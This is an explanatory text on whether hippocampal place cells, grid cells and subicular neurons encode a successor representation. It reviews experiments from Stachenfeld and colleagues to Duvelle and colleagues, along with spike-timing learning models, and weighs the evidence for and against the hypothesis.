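The experiments on choices suggest that people and rats store long-run predictions, but they don't show where in the brain. Researchers have looked mostly in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that mammals use for memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, which John O'Keefe discovered in the 1970s. Each fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field, and is mostly silent elsewhere. In an open box, a place field is a roughly round patch with the strongest firing in the middle. The nearby entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many spots in a regular triangular pattern across the floor.

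Researchers traditionally interpreted place cells as a map of where the animal is now. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2014) that the cells also reflect where the animal is likely to be soon. They developed the idea in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017).

### Place cells as columns of the matrix

Under this hypothesis, each place cell represents one place s′. When the animal is at s, the cell's firing rate is proportional to M(s,s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s. The activity of all the cells at one moment is therefore proportional to a row of M, and one cell's activity across the whole environment is proportional to a column.

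In an open box where the animal wanders at random, each column is a round patch that fades with distance, just like an ordinary place field. The two interpretations differ only when the animal's movements are less even. Consider the cell for square 5 of a long track, with γ = 0.9:

| Animal's position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs from left to right | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
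| Steps left or right at random | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.44 | 2.29 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The field is symmetrical when the animal moves randomly, but when it always runs right, the field stretches backwards, because only the squares before square 5 predict a visit to it. Mayank Mehta and colleagues observed this backward stretch in rats that ran repeatedly in one direction along a track (1997, 2000). A code for distance from the centre of the field, or for the shortest path to it, would not produce this skew, because neither depends on which way the animal usually runs.

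Place fields should also bend around barriers. Suppose two squares are next to each other, but a wall between them makes the shortest route eight steps long. For an animal that takes this route, the cell for the square behind the wall fires at 0.9⁸, or 43 percent of its peak, instead of the 90 percent it would reach without the wall. Alvernhe and colleagues (2011) put barriers in a maze to force rats to detour, and found that fields near the barrier changed much more than fields farther away. The successor representation produces the same pattern, because discounting limits how far the change spreads. This is weaker evidence than the skew, since a code for path length also bends around walls.

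The third prediction concerns reward, which does not appear in M but changes how the animal behaves, and that changes M. Hollup and colleagues (2001) had rats swim around a ring-shaped pool of cloudy water until they found a hidden platform where they could rest. The segment with the platform contained the most place field centres, and the segment just before it contained the second most. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated animal that lingered near the platform and always swam in one direction. Its fields stretched backwards from the platform, so the preceding segment also gained activity.

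Their model also wrongly predicts that the place field at the platform is larger than other fields. Suppose the animal stays at the platform for another step with probability 0.8. The platform cell's peak is then 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6, compared with 1 for a place the animal only passes through. If a cell counts as active above 0.5, an ordinary field begins six squares before its own place, and the platform cell's field begins 18 squares before the platform. Hollup and colleagues found fields of about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues therefore call their model an incomplete account of how reward affects place fields. How strongly fields cluster in the model also depends on the firing rate that researchers count as baseline.

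The hypothesis also applies outside physical space, because M is defined for any set of states. Schapiro and colleagues showed people sequences of abstract images from a network with several clusters, where each image was usually followed by another from the same cluster. Activity patterns in the hippocampus were more alike for images with similar successors. In another experiment, people learned routes in a virtual city with teleporters, so travel time did not depend only on distance. Objects at locations close in either space or time came to produce more similar hippocampal activity, and each effect remained after the researchers controlled for the other.

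### Grid cells as eigenvectors

Stachenfeld and colleagues also suggest that grid cells store a compressed version of M as its eigenvectors, which are patterns that M scales without changing their shape. If a step of random movement multiplies a pattern by λ, M multiplies it by 1/(1 − γλ). On the ring of 100 squares discussed earlier, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces this factor from about 84 to 10 for a pattern that varies slowly around the ring, and from about 5 to 4 for one that varies faster. Because γ changes only these factors and not the patterns, one set of grid cells could support predictions over several horizons. Dropping the patterns that vary fastest would also smooth out noise without blurring predictions across walls.

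In a square room, the eigenvectors' simulated grid patterns usually line up with the walls, and in a circular one their orientation varies. Krupic and colleagues (2015) found the same in rats. They also found that grids in the two halves of a trapezoid resembled each other less than those in the two halves of a square, and the eigenvectors reproduce this difference. In a maze of parallel corridors, both real and simulated grids break into pieces that repeat in alternate corridors.

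Eigenvectors of the successor representation match real grid cells imperfectly. In rectangular rooms, an eigenvector's spacing can differ along the long and short walls, while a real grid's spacing is about the same in every direction. Dordek and colleagues obtained more regular triangular grids by allowing only non-negative values and letting the components overlap. But they started from simulated place cells with ordinary round fields that did not encode predictions. Grid patterns could therefore come from compressing a plain map of positions, so they are weak evidence for a successor representation.

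### Four dots in the visual cortex

Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, looked beyond the hippocampus for a successor-like code in the human primary visual cortex (V1), where each small area responds to one part of the visual field. They showed 35 people four dots at different places on a screen, one after another in less than half a second, always in the order A-B-C-D. After 512 practice trials, the participants did 576 more in a brain scanner, and on a third of those they saw only one of the four dots.

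When B appears alone, a successor representation should produce activity at the places for C and D but not for A. A code that only records which dots belong together should reactivate all of them equally. V1 was more active at the places of later dots than earlier ones, by about 1.1 standard deviations across participants. The hippocampus represents screen positions only coarsely, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the dots' positions from its activity. The classifier was right 15 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance, and its output also favoured later dots, by about 0.46 standard deviations.

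These results support prediction in one direction, but the range of that prediction is less clear. Ekman and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.14 per dot in V1. Relative to the current dot, the expected activity is 14 percent for the next dot and 2 percent for the one after. This pattern is hard to distinguish from predicting only the next dot. The successor model fitted V1 better than the model without direction, but by a smaller margin (p = 0.028). V1 activity at the places of earlier dots also fell below the baseline, while a successor representation would leave those dots out.

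After the main task, the participants saw single dots again. V1 activity no longer reflected the learned sequence, but hippocampal activity did. It now reflected how close in time two dots had been, regardless of which came first, and this symmetrical pattern fitted the data better than a successor representation (p = 0.003). The hippocampal response therefore did not remain directional after the task.

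### Longer horizons in the subiculum

CA1, one of the main place cell regions, sends signals to the subiculum, which provides much of the hippocampus's output. Subicular neurons respond to varied things, including walls and corners. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2025) asked whether one calculation could explain this variety. They used simulated CA1 place cells as the features φ and learned successor features ψ from recorded rodent paths. Because rats and mice tend to run along walls and pause in corners, many successor features stretched along walls or covered several corners.

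Bennett and colleagues compared these features with recordings from nine rats and five mice. About 41 percent of the subicular cells met a standard test for wall-responsive cells, as did 36 percent of the successor features and 24 percent of the simulated place cells. In a square box, 7 percent of real cells and 6 percent of successor features responded to corners, while none of the simulated place cells did. They also tested the boundary vector model, in which each cell responds to a wall at a particular distance and direction, and report that it overestimates the share of wall-responsive cells by 59 percentage points. This error counts less against the model than its size suggests, because the test classifies a cell as wall-responsive if it resembles a cell from the boundary vector model, so all of that model's own cells pass.

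A better test compares the activity of whole populations of cells between different parts of the box. The correlations between each model and the recordings were:

| Model | Subiculum | CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features from real paths | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Successor features from simulated random paths | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Simulated place cells without prediction | 0.79 | 0.82 |

In the subiculum, adding prediction to the model improved the fit, and so did using the animals' real habits. In CA1, the three models' fits did not differ detectably, so an experimenter recording there in an open box could not tell a successor representation from an ordinary map of positions.

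Bennett and colleagues then varied γ to find the best fit for each region. The subicular recordings fitted best at 0.99375 to 0.995. With about ten steps per second and a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, these values correspond to predictions over 16 to 20 seconds. The best values for CA1 were 0.9 to 0.95, or one to two seconds. The method may explain part of this difference, because at γ = 0 the successor features are the simulated place cells themselves, so recordings of place cells are likely to fit better at a small γ.

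They also checked whether fields near walls shifted when an animal changed the direction it usually ran through them. Subicular fields shifted against the direction of travel, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.22 across 147 cells. In CA1 it was −0.11 across 105 cells and not significant, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

### Learning predictions with spikes

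Learning M by temporal differences needs an error signal for every predicted state, and neuroscientists do not know of such signals in the hippocampus. George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023) show in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* that two known properties of hippocampal neurons could produce similar learning.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) strengthens the connection from one neuron to another when the first fires shortly before the second, and weakens it when the first fires shortly after. The two spikes must come within about 20 to 50 milliseconds of each other, which is too short to link separate places directly as an animal runs between them. At 16 centimetres per second, the speed George and colleagues simulated, an animal takes almost two seconds to travel 30 centimetres.

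The other property is a hippocampal rhythm called theta, of about eight to ten cycles per second. As a rat crosses a cell's place field, the cell fires earlier in each successive cycle. Cells whose fields the rat is about to leave therefore fire first, and cells whose fields it has just entered fire last. Each cycle covers the rat's path from just behind it to just ahead of it in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for STDP.

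Suppose a rat always runs from A to B. CA3 sends input to CA1, and in each theta cycle where the CA3 cell for A and the CA1 cell for B are both active, the CA3 cell fires just before the CA1 cell. The connection from A to B strengthens, and the one from B to A weakens. The CA1 cell for B then starts to fire when the rat is still at A, so its place field has stretched backwards.

George and colleagues simulated a rat running around a five-metre loop for 30 minutes and compared the learned connections with an M learned by temporal differences from the same experience. The connections explained 87 percent of the variance in M. Without the theta shift, they explained 63 percent and lacked the bias towards the direction of travel. They also took 11.5 minutes instead of 2.5 to explain half the variance. When the simulated rat ran back and forth, theta mattered less because there was no consistent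 direction to learn.

Experiments with drugs that block NMDA receptors, which neurons need for some kinds of learning, fit this account. Stachenfeld and colleagues note that these drugs prevent the lasting backward growth of place fields but leave the theta shift intact, so the theta shift alone does not produce that growth. George and colleagues predict that suppressing theta would prevent the skew from developing in a new environment but leave most of it in place in a familiar one. In their model, a connection can switch from exciting a neuron to inhibiting it, which real connections do not do.

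Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, use a different timing rule and prove it equivalent to a known form of temporal-difference learning. Which form depends on how long the animal spends in each place. While the animal moves at normal speed, predictions spread back one place at a time, like those of the agent that needed three runs to learn the row for A in the maze. During replay, when the hippocampus rapidly repeats a remembered path, the same rule lets the network learn from the whole path at once. The rule needs no separate error signal, because an unexpected move strengthens connections more than it weakens them. They also suggest that replay could help an animal find shortcuts it has never taken.

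Place fields get larger from one end of the hippocampus to the other, which may give an animal predictions over several horizons. In George and colleagues' simulations, this worked only if cells with small fields did not connect to cells with large fields. Otherwise, the long-range predictions overwrote the short-range ones.

More recent models examine the learning rule and its inputs. *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* (2025) examines how the learning rule's symmetry in time affects predictions and generalization in navigation. If the order of spikes does not matter, the link from place A to place B becomes as strong as the link from B to A. This is harmless if the animal wanders, but it makes the predictions wrong if the animal always runs the same way. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) builds a predictive map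 from the varied signals that reach the hippocampus, including grid, boundary, object and reward signals, and uses it to explain why place cells reorganise when the context changes.

### Locked doors and unchanged place cells

Most of the evidence from barriers is weakened by the fact that adding a barrier changes the shape of the space and the animal's movements as well as the connections between places. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, changed only the connections. Five rats pushed through doors to move between four identical boxes arranged in a square. The experimenters could lock a door without changing how it looked, so a rat could find out only by pushing it. A bell told the rat which box would have food next.

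Each daily series began with two sessions with every door open, followed by two with either one door locked or all four doors open in only one direction, and ended with one with every door open. The rats learned quickly, pushing less on locked doors from the first quarter of the first changed session. If their CA1 cells held a successor representation, firing near those doors should have changed.

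Within 25 centimetres of the doors, place cell activity changed no more after the experimenters locked them than between the two sessions with open doors. The same was true of the size, position and firing rate of the place fields. When the experimenters locked one door, only 3 of the 56 cells with fields near it changed in a way that could reflect the new connections, no more than expected by chance. The measurements were sensitive enough to detect a gradual drift in firing over the day. The result was surprising because earlier work, such as *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template* (2014), had proposed that place cells may respond more to how a space connects than to its distances and angles.

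The result is hard to reconcile with the 2017 hypothesis, but there are possible explanations. Duvelle and colleagues mostly analysed periods when the rats were searching for food within a box, to keep running speed and direction similar across sessions. A rat that spends half a minute or more in one box rarely crosses a door, so locking it has little effect on where the rat will be in the next second or two. If CA1 predicts only that far ahead, as Bennett and colleagues estimate, the expected change is small and limited to places beside the door. Most fields did not extend through the doors even when they were open, so locking the doors could change them only slightly. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that successor-like patterns might appear when animals repeat the same routes, and that the connections between boxes could be stored elsewhere, perhaps in CA3, the subiculum or the entorhinal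 cortex. Repeating the experiment in the subiculum, which is estimated to predict further ahead, would be a stronger test.

Another explanation is that walls determine place fields directly. In the boundary vector model, place cells get their input from boundary cells, which respond to walls. This explains why a new barrier changes nearby fields and a locked door does not. But the simplest version predicts that a place cell will fire at the same spot in each of several identical boxes, and most cells in the four-box maze did not. The boundary and successor accounts are also compatible. *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation* (de Cothi and Barry, 2020) uses boundary cells as the features φ and treats place cells as the successor features that an animal learns from them.

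### Successor representations and other kinds of prediction

Neurons that predict the future do not necessarily store M, because a planner with a one-step model can also produce activity for upcoming states, with less for distant ones. Ekman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. They favour stored predictions because participants had no decision to make on single-dot trials, and so no obvious reason to plan.

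The backward skew on a track is the best evidence against a plain map of positions, and the effect of real paths on the subicular fit is further evidence against it. Neither excludes a planner that simulates the animal's usual route. A planner and a successor representation differ most clearly just after a change, as in the revaluation tests. If an animal learns that a reward has moved, a planner's predictions should shift to the new route at once. The place fields in Stachenfeld and colleagues' model should stay the same until the animal has followed a new route several times. In people who have learned the sequence A-B-C-D, an experimenter could swap C and D and show them only that part. A planner that sees A would then predict the new order, while a successor representation without replay would keep predicting the old one. Ekman and colleagues suggest changing the dot sequence to test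 this.

Such experiments would need to measure the activity before the subject's behaviour changes, and to account for replay, which can make a successor representation look like a planner.

### Habits, goals and the location of reward weights

If place cells depend on the animal's policy, the hippocampus does not hold a map that is fully separate from goals. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that when the reward moves, the map still reflects the animal's old habits. In their simulated branching maze, a map learned from more random behaviour worked better when the reward moved to a very different place, but gave less of an advantage when it moved nearby. They conclude that an animal should keep trying random actions until it is very certain of the best path.

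Rats learn to fear a box faster if they have spent a few minutes exploring it before they receive a shock there. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that exploring teaches the rats which parts of the box lead to which others, so a single shock lowers the value of the whole box. When they slowed the learning of M in their simulation to imitate hippocampal damage, exploring first helped less.

An animal that uses M also needs somewhere to store its reward weights. Russek and colleagues suggest that connections from the hippocampus to the ventral striatum could hold them. They also consider the prefrontal cortex a plausible site for the successor representation itself. Parts of the prefrontal cortex project to another region of the striatum.

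The hippocampus may not fully separate predictions from rewards. The lateral entorhinal cortex is thought to send it information about rewards and objects, and *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* (2023) lists value among the many things hippocampal neurons have been found to represent. If "this place has food" is part of the state, moving the food changes the states as well as the reward weights, and the animal has to learn new predictions for the changed states.
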